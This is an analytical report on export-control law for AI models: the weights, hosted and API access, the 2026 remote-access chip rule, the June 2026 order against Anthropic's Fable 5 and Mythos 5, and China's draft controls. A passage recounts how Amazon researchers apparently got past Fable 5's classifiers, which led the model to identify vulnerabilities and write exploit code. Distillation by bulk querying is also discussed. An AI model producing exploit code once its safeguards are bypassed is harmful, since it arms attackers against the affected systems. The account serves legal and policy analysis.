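Since the removal of 4E091, the Commerce Control List has had no category written specifically for AI model weights. Unpublished weights can still be subject to the Export Administration Regulations without being on the list, but exporters then generally need a licence only for certain destinations, recipients and uses, such as an embargoed country or a missile programme.

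A category written for other technology might also cover a specialised model. The list controls technology for developing and producing many kinds of equipment, and the weights of a model built to design such equipment could arguably count as that technology. A model trained on military technical data might fall under the State Department's rules for weapons. Both arguments depend on what the model contains or enables, and neither would easily apply to a general model just because it is large.

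As a result, list-based controls are now much tighter on chips than on the models that run on them. The November rule requires licences to export advanced chips to Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned recipients. But an American developer would need no licence to send a Brazilian company the weights of a closed model trained with 10^27 operations, unless a narrower rule or an individual order applied.

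## Cloud services under export law

4E091 controlled exports of weights but not the use of hosted models. BIS had made this distinction years before it was concerned about AI, in three advisory opinions (letters answering a company's question about the rules). Two concerned what a cloud provider sends to its customers, and the third what the provider's foreign staff can see.

### The opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

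In the earliest opinion, BIS (2009) told an unnamed company that its service, renting out computing power over the internet, is not subject to the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore does not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

BIS attached some limits. A provider that sends a customer a controlled program or an unpublished manual is exporting it. American companies also need a licence for any service that they know will directly help with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. "Knowledge" includes being aware that such help is highly probable, but the company had told BIS that it could not see what its customers were running, so this limit would rarely have affected it.

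The opinion leaves a gap when a foreign customer downloads results from an American data centre. Under the opinion, the provider is not the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit. But the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States, so BIS added that the foreign customer can't be the exporter either. Apparently no one counts as the exporter, even though the file leaves the country. This mattered little for weather simulations, but a foreign company can also rent American chips, train a model on them and download the weights.

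In 2011 BIS decided that a cloud provider makes no deemed export if its foreign network administrators see customers' stored controlled files, because the provider is not an exporter. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that a person who gives a foreigner access to controlled technology is a deemed exporter even without exporting anything, which is why the law calls the export "deemed". The objection seems right. BIS also left open whether the customer is liable for what the provider's staff see. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) complained that BIS's opinions put the burden of compliance on the users of cloud services.

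BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning from computing power to finished software. The customers used an application on the provider's server without downloading it. They sent in data and got processed data back, so BIS found no export of software, even where the customer was a foreign government and the application contained encryption that would have needed a licence to send to that government. BIS added that there "may be export of technology" in such a case, but did not explain when.

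One objection is that the distinction between hosted use and a copy makes no practical difference to the user. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of a foreigner who uses Photoshop on an American server as if it were on their own hard drive, apart from a slight lag. Similarly, someone who wants a model to write malware can get the same code from an API as from a copy of the weights. However, the provider of a hosted model can refuse requests or close the account. Hosted use is therefore nearly as risky as a copy if a single answer could do the damage, but much less risky if the concern is that a copy can't be recalled.

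### Encrypted files and their keys

The opinions mostly concerned cloud providers. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote its definitions, partly to explain how the controls apply to files companies store in the cloud. Under the new definition of "release", a foreign person who inspects an item receives controlled technology only if the inspection "reveals" it to them, so someone who only carries a locked disk does not receive the technology on it.

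The same rule created an exclusion for encrypted files. Under BIS's current text, sending, taking or storing technology or software is not an export if it meets four conditions:

1. The file is unclassified.
2. It stays encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party gets the means to decrypt it.
3. The encryption meets a US government standard, FIPS 140-2 or its successor, or is at least as effective.
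4. Nobody intentionally stores the file in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

The sender and the recipient can be the same person, so a company can keep an encrypted backup abroad. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) gives the example of a company that backs up its emails on a foreign server. The company does not have to check whether the emails contain controlled technology, as long as it gives no foreigner the means to read them.

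A person who hands over a password or decryption key, knowing that this will release technology without a required licence, needs the same level of permission as they would to transfer the technology itself. In effect, BIS regulates the point at which someone has both the file and the key.

The exclusion for encrypted data works well for storage, but it normally stops applying when the model runs. To answer a question, a processor multiplies numbers derived from the question by the model's weights, and ordinary processors can do this only with decrypted weights. The operator therefore has to supply the key and keep readable weights in memory for as long as the model runs. Methods for calculating directly on encrypted numbers are far too slow for a large model. An American developer can therefore use the exclusion to keep a spare copy in Ireland, but not to serve Irish customers from an Irish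 data centre.

### One set of weights in five arrangements

Suppose an American developer has no licence to export its weights, and the weights need one for every foreign destination, as most weights covered by 4E091 did. Suppose also that the weights count as "technology", which is how BIS classified them in 4E091.

| Arrangement | Does a copy leave the United States? | Who exports? |
|---|---|---|
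| A foreign user queries a US server | No | Nobody |
| Readable weights sit on the developer's own server abroad | Yes | The developer |
| Encrypted weights sit abroad and the key stays at home | Yes, in unreadable form | Nobody, if the four conditions hold |
| A foreign customer runs the decrypted weights in a cloud it rents abroad | Yes | The developer, though a hardware-protected enclave makes this arguable |
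| A foreign engineer opens the files in the United States | No | The developer, through a deemed export |

**A query to a US server.** The answer in the table follows from the 2014 opinion, but that opinion concerned ordinary applications. BIS's letters also apply only to the facts the requesting company described. The order Anthropic received in June 2026, which it treated as covering hosted use, made the answer less certain.

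The model's answers raise a separate problem because a chatbot supplies much of the content itself, whereas in 2009 the customer supplied the data and chose the program. If a chatbot gives a user in Iran unpublished instructions for making controlled equipment, the developer may have exported technology even though the weights never moved. BIS may have had such cases in mind when it mentioned exports of technology in 2014.

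API keys may also cause difficulty. Since December 2024, BIS has controlled a "software license key" at the same level as the software it lets someone use. If a model counts as software, a literal reading could require a developer to get a licence before giving a foreign customer an API key. BIS probably meant keys that unlock an installed copy, since the provision discusses exporting the software and its key together. But The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes the exemption for hosted software as depending on the user not receiving such a key, so clarification from BIS would be useful.

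The clearest case is a server abroad. The EAR define an export as sending an item out of the United States "in any manner", so the developer exports the weights by uploading them to the server, even if it owns the server and only Americans can log in. Customers who then query the server do not cause a further export, at least by the reasoning of the 2014 opinion, in which BIS also considered software hosted abroad. A Brazilian customer could therefore get the same answer from Virginia or São Paulo, but the developer would need a licence only for the copy in São Paulo. If it employed an Argentine technician there who could open the file, it might also need permission for a "deemed reexport" to Argentina.

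**Encrypted storage.** Many companies let their cloud provider manage their encryption keys. The provider may then count as a third party with the means to decrypt the file, which would make the upload an export from the start. The word "intentionally" protects a developer whose provider moves a backup to China without telling it. A thief who copies the encrypted file can keep it until the key leaks, perhaps years later. The thief would then have a working model, but the developer would probably not have broken the rule on keys, because it did not knowingly hand one over.

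Suppose a Brazilian bank rents cloud machines in São Paulo and the developer installs its model on them. The developer exports both the weights and the means to read them. The cloud company only rents out computing power, so under the 2009 opinion it exports nothing. Without further protection, an administrator at the bank or the cloud company might be able to copy the weights from memory.

An enclave, a protected part of a processor and its memory that the machine's owner cannot read, is meant to prevent this. The developer's server checks a signed report of which program is running inside, then sends the key directly to the enclave. The bank can use the model, but neither the bank nor the cloud company sees the weights.

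BIS's rules on exports and encryption do not mention enclaves. A developer could argue that the weights stay encrypted until they reach its own "security boundary", which is inside somebody else's machine, and that no foreign person has inspected them. This is a good argument that the weights have not been released, but a weak one that they have not been exported. The encryption exclusion covers sending, taking and storing a file but does not mention running it, and there is now a decrypted copy in Brazil. Researchers have also repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves, so BIS would have reason to treat an enclave as less secure than a key kept in the United States. Still, a copy in a good enclave in São Paulo may be harder to steal than an unencrypted copy on a badly run server in California, for which the developer needs no licence.

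An engineer in the United States who opens a file of weights learns almost nothing by reading it, but could copy it and run it elsewhere, so it is unclear what it means for an inspection to "reveal" weights. BIS evidently thought that the rule on deemed exports could apply, because it exempted many regular employees from 4E091. But deemed exports cover technology and source code, "not object code". Rozenshtein's comparison of weights to object code, which weakens a developer's claim to free speech, would help the developer here. If the engineer worked for a cloud provider and saw the weights among a customer's files, the 2011 opinion suggests that the provider would not have made a deemed export.

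### The Remote Access Security Act

Chips raised the same question in a more urgent form. From 2022 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on such chips in other countries. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a think tank, calculates that if reports of 670,000 rented H100-equivalents are right, renting would raise China's supply of advanced computing power by about 60 percent. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI.)

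The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licences for remote use. The House of Representatives passed it 369–22 in January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins, after an earlier version stalled in the Senate. One supporter argued that if "you can't buy it", you shouldn't be able to rent it either.

The House text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), covers a foreign person's access over a network to any item under US export jurisdiction if the Commerce Secretary determines that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Representative Michael Baumgartner told the House during the debate that the bill concerned people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the text is not limited to them.

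The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) would control remote access only to items on the Commerce Control List, and only if their use has "demonstrated" a serious risk, for example by training a model that makes weapons of mass destruction substantially easier to build. The user must reach the item through "infrastructure as a service", which means renting basic computing resources and choosing what to run on them. The new powers would expire after ten years.

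The Senate version would not let BIS require a license to use an ordinary closed model, because general-purpose models are not on the control list now that BIS has removed 4E091, and a chatbot is a finished service rather than rented infrastructure. The House version probably would, as IAPS points out. Neither version would cover published weights, which are outside the EAR, but BIS could still restrict the chips that run them.

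IAPS thinks the Senate version is too narrow even for chips, because a company could train its model on a managed platform instead of renting basic machines. It proposes adding platforms on which a customer can "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" a model. The word "operate" might also cover some API services, so Congress would need to draft the provision carefully if it wanted to regulate only computing power.

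Under the bill, no one would need a licence until BIS wrote regulations requiring one. The bill had not become law when WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) came out on 18 November. If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The November 2026 rule on remote use of chips

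BIS issued a rule without waiting for the bill. BIS (2026) announced on 15 November that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement inside the government. The rule took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which applies while BIS collects comments.

The rule attaches to chips and depends on who uses them remotely. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre gives, or will give, companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million units of aggregate "total processing performance". The limit also applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. According to WilmerHale, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation if the data centre refuses to provide enough information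 about its customers.

Total processing performance combines a chip's speed with the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, these chips would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that 4E091 used as its threshold. But with 80 gigabytes of memory each, they could hold nearly 40 copies of NVIDIA's 1.6-terabyte version of Kimi K3, before allowing for working memory. The threshold is therefore low enough to affect companies that serve models as well as those that train them.

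Chips already in place can also come under the rule. Under the EAR, an in-country transfer includes a change in an item's end use, so a data centre in Malaysia can "transfer" a chip without moving it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) confirms that an operator needs permission to start providing the restricted access with chips it already has. The chip's status therefore depends on its end use, which is something like Colour.

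Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule applies when somebody uses remote access to train or supply models for the restricted companies. A Singapore firm that used enough American chips to serve Kimi K3 to customers in China could therefore need a US licence, even though the model is Chinese and its weights are free. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement.

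The rule seems not to cover chips that never leave the United States, since nobody has exported them and an in-country transfer takes place in a foreign country. BIS said it aimed to prevent circumvention through data centres in third countries. The rule apparently would not stop a Chinese company from using a model on a server in Virginia.

### Whether BIS had the authority

BIS presents the rule as a logical extension of its controls on chips, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, and export rules have long depended on what the recipient will do with an item. On this view, BIS is licensing the chip and has merely added another forbidden use.

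WilmerHale doubts that the Act supports everything in the rule. BIS had told companies since 2009 that providing computing power was not subject to the EAR. It had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing it needed the new power. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate bill, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model on remote chips.

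McCormick's statement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a senator promoting a bill in 2025 has good reason to stress the gap it would fill, and courts will be interpreting a law from 2018. BIS's own change of position is harder to discount. The rule is easiest to defend when a supplier ships a chip knowing that the buyer will rent it to a restricted company, since this is close to an ordinary control on end use. It is much harder to defend when an operator imported its chips legally and later takes on a new customer. WilmerHale also notes that existing data centres above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days to continue, but that BIS does not identify which prohibition the licence would exempt them from.

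BIS also claims that some of these arrangements were already illegal. In October 2023 it barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, and it now reads this phrase to include renting the chips to such an entity. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the idea that the ban had existed all along without anyone noticing, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past arrangements "contestable". BIS's claim is more plausible as WilmerHale describes it, covering cases where the Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of the data centre's computing power. A centre built mainly for one Chinese customer is arguably "for" that customer, while one that rents it a few machines is not.

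Most of the cloud opinions still apply under the rule. The Legal 500 concludes that the rule narrows the old position without entirely overturning it, so a foreign company can still use ordinary hosted software without the provider exporting anything.

### API access under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats hosted access differently. Its duties begin when a provider places a model "on the market", which means making it available in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity. The provider need not charge for it. A recital in the Act's explanatory introduction lists APIs, downloads and physical copies as ways to place a model on the market. An American developer that lets French customers query a server in Virginia can therefore place its model on the European market without sending a copy to Europe.

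The developer must then document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also assess and reduce that risk and protect the model against theft. Publishing the weights takes them out of the EAR in the United States, but in the EU it is another way to place the model on the market. Open models without systemic risk are exempt from some of the EU duties.

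A broad definition works for the EU because the AI Act mainly assigns responsibility for a model, and a provider can meet its duties once for millions of users. If BIS adopted the same definition for exports, a developer might need a licence for each foreign customer. The EU's separate regulation on dual-use goods, not the AI Act, determines what counts as an export from Europe.

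## The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The EU treats API access as a way of placing a model on the market. US export law had generally not restricted the use of hosted models until 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before making two of its models available to foreigners. Ordinary users of these models received only answers, not the weights, so the order raised the question of whether answering a foreigner's prompt can be an export.

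Anthropic had launched the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking and other dangerous tasks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

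### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that, until further notice, the company needed a licence to export or transfer the models to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. *License to model* (2026), a guide by the law firm HSF Kramer, puts the deadline at 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

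In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported, but Fable 5 stayed restricted.

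Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and report them, work with the government on how to release current and future models, and disclose any malicious use of Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

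The exemption of 26 June makes most sense as a decision about users, because it freed Mythos 5 first, although that version had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. A hundred vetted institutions may be less dangerous with a lightly guarded model than the whole public with a heavily guarded one. The two models should have had the same treatment if the danger lay in the weights, and Fable 5 was the safer one if it lay in what a user could get out of them.

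### The disputed jailbreak

The order followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said the jailbreak was serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly turned to export controls.

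Anthropic disputed almost all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said it had received only verbal evidence from the government, and that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. It later tested other models and found that all of them, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved it.

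Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the Amazon report itself showed nothing new, even though the company had a strong interest in that result. They are weaker evidence about what else the technique might have made possible. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

Lutnick's letter gave a different reason for the order: the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Semafor reports that the government also worried about a Mythos partner with links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cites a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group might distil Mythos. Anthropic says nobody had raised this concern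 with it. These worries call for different remedies, such as better classifiers against jailbreaks and checks on partners' links to China.

Hoefer distinguishes two tests for whether a model needs controls. Under the first, the answer depends only on what the model adds to abilities adversaries can already get elsewhere, which makes Anthropic's comparison with other models nearly decisive. Under the second, any model with a sensitive ability needs controls, whatever else is available. Hoefer's argument for the second is that nobody can recall an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

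The argument is weaker for hosted models, because Anthropic did recall Fable 5 within hours, though not the answers that users already had.

### What the letter covered

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately notify one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to suppliers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

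Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used it. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before it identifies such a technology.

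The second power covers goods that may reach military intelligence users in specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the order applied to every foreign person. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. A Canadian civilian therefore needed the same permission as a Russian intelligence officer. The government could reply that an intelligence officer can pose as a Canadian civilian, but that reasoning would justify a worldwide ban on almost anything.

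Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists the transactions the letter covered: sending the models out of the United States, sending them from one foreign country to another, transferring them within a foreign country, and releasing them to a foreign person in the United States. None of these obviously covers a user typing a question into a chatbot. Anthropic could have left the models on and argued, based on BIS's cloud opinions, that it was exporting nothing, but it would have risked criminal penalties if it was wrong.

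The second letter suggests that the department also thought the order covered hosted use. The letter exempted organisations that were waiting to use Mythos 5 again, not to receive a copy of its weights.

Lutnick defined the restricted models by name. This avoided deciding how similar two files must be to count as the same model, but it left out a stronger model with a different name. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, which supports the order, objects that foreign employees barred from Mythos 5 could still have used a better, unreleased successor. It cites reports that Anthropic finished training such a model in late June. A 4-bit copy of Mythos 5 would presumably still have counted as "the Mythos model", but a model distilled from it would not.

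### Control of the weights

The order could have targeted the models' weights, particular answers, or any use of the models. Rozenshtein considers weights the best fit for export law, because they are the item itself. But a control on weights would have left nearly all of Anthropic's customers unaffected. It would have required a licence to put a copy on a server abroad, and it might have restricted the company's foreign researchers in the United States.

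According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic might have escaped such a control by arguing that Fable 5 was already published, since the EAR exclude widely available software. This defence seems weak for the weights, because the public could use Fable 5 but could not get a copy to pass on.

Whether the control would have covered the researchers depends on whether weights are "technology" or "software". If they are software, they most resemble object code, which the deemed export rule excludes. Letting a French engineer in San Francisco open the files would then not be a deemed export, but emailing the files to Paris would still be an export.

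BIS had classed weights as technology under 4E091, a control it wasn't enforcing by June 2026. Deemed export rules apply to technology, but the EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick's letter did not identify any such item, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The definition mentions "models", but that word was there by 1996, so it can hardly refer to chatbots.

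| If weights are | A copy goes abroad | A foreign employee opens the file in the US | Difficulty for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Export | Deemed export, if this "reveals" the technology | It has to identify an item the weights help to develop, produce or use |
| Software in object code | Export | No deemed export | Weights are numbers that a program uses, not a list of instructions |

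The department could not label the weights in whatever way suited each purpose. To restrict Anthropic's own staff in the United States, it needed the weights to count as technology, and it then had to explain what they were technology for.

### Control of the answers

A chatbot's answer is easier to describe as technology. If a model explains how to build a controlled radar component, the user has received information needed to produce a controlled item, and it makes no difference that no human wrote it. Rozenshtein suggests the same could apply to answers that help someone use controlled software for cyberattacks.

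Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports a test in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading US developers plain questions about several categories of military equipment, without using jailbreaks. An ITAR expert helped judge the answers. Every model produced information that was probably controlled in at least one category. Nobody built the equipment to check the instructions, so the test is better evidence of the answers' legal status than of their usefulness to an enemy.

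The developer is probably the exporter in such a case. It decides who may use the model and which safeguards to install, while the foreign user is the recipient. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a developer can be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering.

The exclusion for published information protects an answer that repeats a public web page. But a model, though it learns largely from public text, can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, which is close to what the government accused *The Progressive* of doing. An answer given to one user is also not available to the public merely because anyone could have asked the same question.

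The argument about answers is sound within its scope, but it only weakly supports the June order. It would justify requiring a licence to give particular information to particular people. A reply that needs no licence for a Canadian in Canada may need one for a South African in the United States, and the law may forbid it entirely for a Russian in Russia. The order made no such distinctions. It applied equally to a foreigner's request for a poem and a request for an exploit, and Lutnick did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone make.

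The government would therefore have to defend the ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, which brings the dispute back to the Amazon report.

### Control of access

The broadest theory is that letting a foreigner use a model "releases" the model itself. Anthropic understood the order this way, and this theory is the hardest to reconcile with the regulations.

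In 2016, BIS decided that an inspection must "reveal" technology to count as a release, and explained that "potential access" was not enough. A Fable 5 user sees none of the model's weights, architecture or code, which suggests that using the model does not release them. The cloud opinions support this reading, and the Remote Access Security Act would be partly unnecessary if BIS already had this power over remote use.

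Harvard Law Review expects the government to reply that access is equivalent to release, because distillation can transfer a model's abilities through its answers alone. On this view, a company that lets a Chinese laboratory query its model without limit is gradually handing over the model.

The *Review* compares a chatbot's answers to object code. Showing object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though programmers can sometimes, with difficulty, work back from it to the source code. The *Review* argues that a chatbot's answers likewise should not count as a release just because distillation is possible.

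This argument is good on the text but less convincing on the danger. The rule on object code presumably seemed tolerable because reverse engineering is laborious, but distillation can be cheap. Fifty accounts each asking 100 questions a day could collect as many examples in 11 days as Stanford used to train Alpaca. Alpaca did not come close to the model that generated its examples in most respects, and copying a leading model's abilities takes far more data, but a well-funded company can pay for that data.

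The government's more basic difficulty is that distillation never reveals the original weights, even when it works perfectly. It transfers ability, while the EAR regulate items and information. Distillation is also a poor reason to cut off everyone. One prompt from a Brazilian student distils nothing, so a rule aimed at distillation would limit bulk use by likely competitors.

The Treasury might have had a better claim to regulate access. Its sanctions on Russia, issued under a separate law on economic emergencies, already cover some cloud services. But that law bars the government from restricting "informational materials", which arguably include a chatbot's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

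### Accusations of distillation

Anthropic had often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories were extracting its models' abilities through systematic queries. In September 2026, three US security agencies similarly accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

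Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers everywhere do use it, often to make smaller versions of their own models. Distilling somebody else's model is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competitors.

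People also disagree about how much distillation explains why Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because a model's weights don't show where its training text came from, and many ordinary web pages now contain text that chatbots wrote.

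A buyer with American accounts or an American intermediary can evade a rule on access. If distillation is the concern, terms of service and monitoring for unusual query patterns are better suited to it than a nationality test, though a contract is hard to enforce against a company in China. Closing the accounts is too late once the distilled model exists, especially if its developer has published the weights.

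### Sorting users by nationality

Nationality is an awkward basis for restricting an online service because an internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not the user's citizenship. The order treated a French student in Boston as a foreign person. It also covered exports of the models to every destination, so on a broad reading it cut off an American in Paris too, even though that customer was not a foreign person.

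Passport checks would not have solved the problem quickly. If a service had 100 million foreign users and its checks wrongly admitted 0.1 percent of them, 100,000 people would get in, and each could be a violation under strict liability. Business accounts are also hard to check, because the developer may know the company but not the employees who use its account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality.

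The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that it might keep some of the researchers who could fix the safeguards from using the model. The exemption of 26 June let them use Mythos 5. The America First Policy Institute estimates that more than half of researchers at the leading AI companies are foreign nationals. It considers this a security risk because a foreign government could recruit or pressure them. Rozenshtein thinks excluding them would threaten America's lead in AI. If the worry is theft, limiting who can copy the weights would address it with much less disruption, since most employees can do their work without a copy.

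Cybersecurity defenders lost access along with everyone else. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to develop its own models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A foreign company that holds an open-weight model on its own server does not risk losing access this way, so such orders may push customers towards open-weight models.

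### Legion LegalTech v. United States

One of Anthropic's customers sued over the order, though Anthropic itself did not. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, employs developers in Canada and had built its product with Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because a small company could not catch up after falling behind competitors.

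MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export control statute. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials. This argument looks weaker, since the protection for those materials limits the Treasury's sanctions and the Commerce Department had relied on a different law.

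The department withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and no court appears to have ruled on its legality. The government can now argue that the case is moot, as Karn's was after the encryption rules changed. But courts sometimes continue with a case when the government has stopped the conduct at issue but could easily resume it. Lutnick's statement that he might reimpose the controls would help Legion argue that its case should continue.

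BIS does not appear to have issued any general rule or guidance on access to models since then. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could list the technical features that worry it in a temporary control category, so that every developer would know the threshold. But BIS's November rule on remote access covers only chips and servers.

The government has meanwhile relied on agreements with developers. Ten days before the export order, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme in which developers let officials test powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, without a public export order. Such an arrangement avoids the dispute over whether access is an export. A customer left off the list also has much less to challenge in court than Legion had.

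## China's draft export controls on AI models

The June order required a licence for foreigners to use two hosted models. China's October 2026 proposal would instead let foreigners use its largest models over the internet without a licence, but would require a developer to get one before sending the weights abroad.

The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published the draft on 16 October and took comments until 15 November. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. The catalogue dates from 2001. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the government added algorithms to it in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American assets. The July 2025 revision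 added several battery technologies, which CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) takes as a sign that China is confident of leading the world in them.

In July 2026, officials were planning stricter AI controls that would stop foreigners from downloading model weights but still let them use models in the cloud, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸將嚴控AI技術出口 研議限制模型訓練關鍵數據轉移至海外*, relaying a *Financial Times* report. Some technology companies warned them that the stricter proposals could slow Chinese AI. The October draft also leaves cloud use unrestricted, but it lets developers publish most weights under a licence that officials say they will grant automatically.

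### What the draft would ban and what it would license

The draft would ban exports of six AI technologies and require licences for 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's guide *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists them. The banned technologies include AI that writes malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, AI agents for defence or core government systems, and large models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data". Companies would need licences to export certain tools that find software flaws, some chip designs, methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, and software that translates Chinese and minority languages to a high standard. They would also need licences for two kinds of large model, one defined by its scale or rank and the other by its training data.

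A model falls into the first kind if it meets any one of three conditions:

1. Its training took at least 10^26 operations, the same number that BIS used in 4E091.
2. It has at least two trillion parameters.
3. It ranks in the global top ten on certain public evaluations at the time of export.

For such a model, the draft covers the weights, key checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for training the model and running it faster. A developer that sent only its training code to a foreign partner would need a licence even if the weights stayed in China. The coverage of training code also matters for open-weight models, because their developers usually keep that code private.

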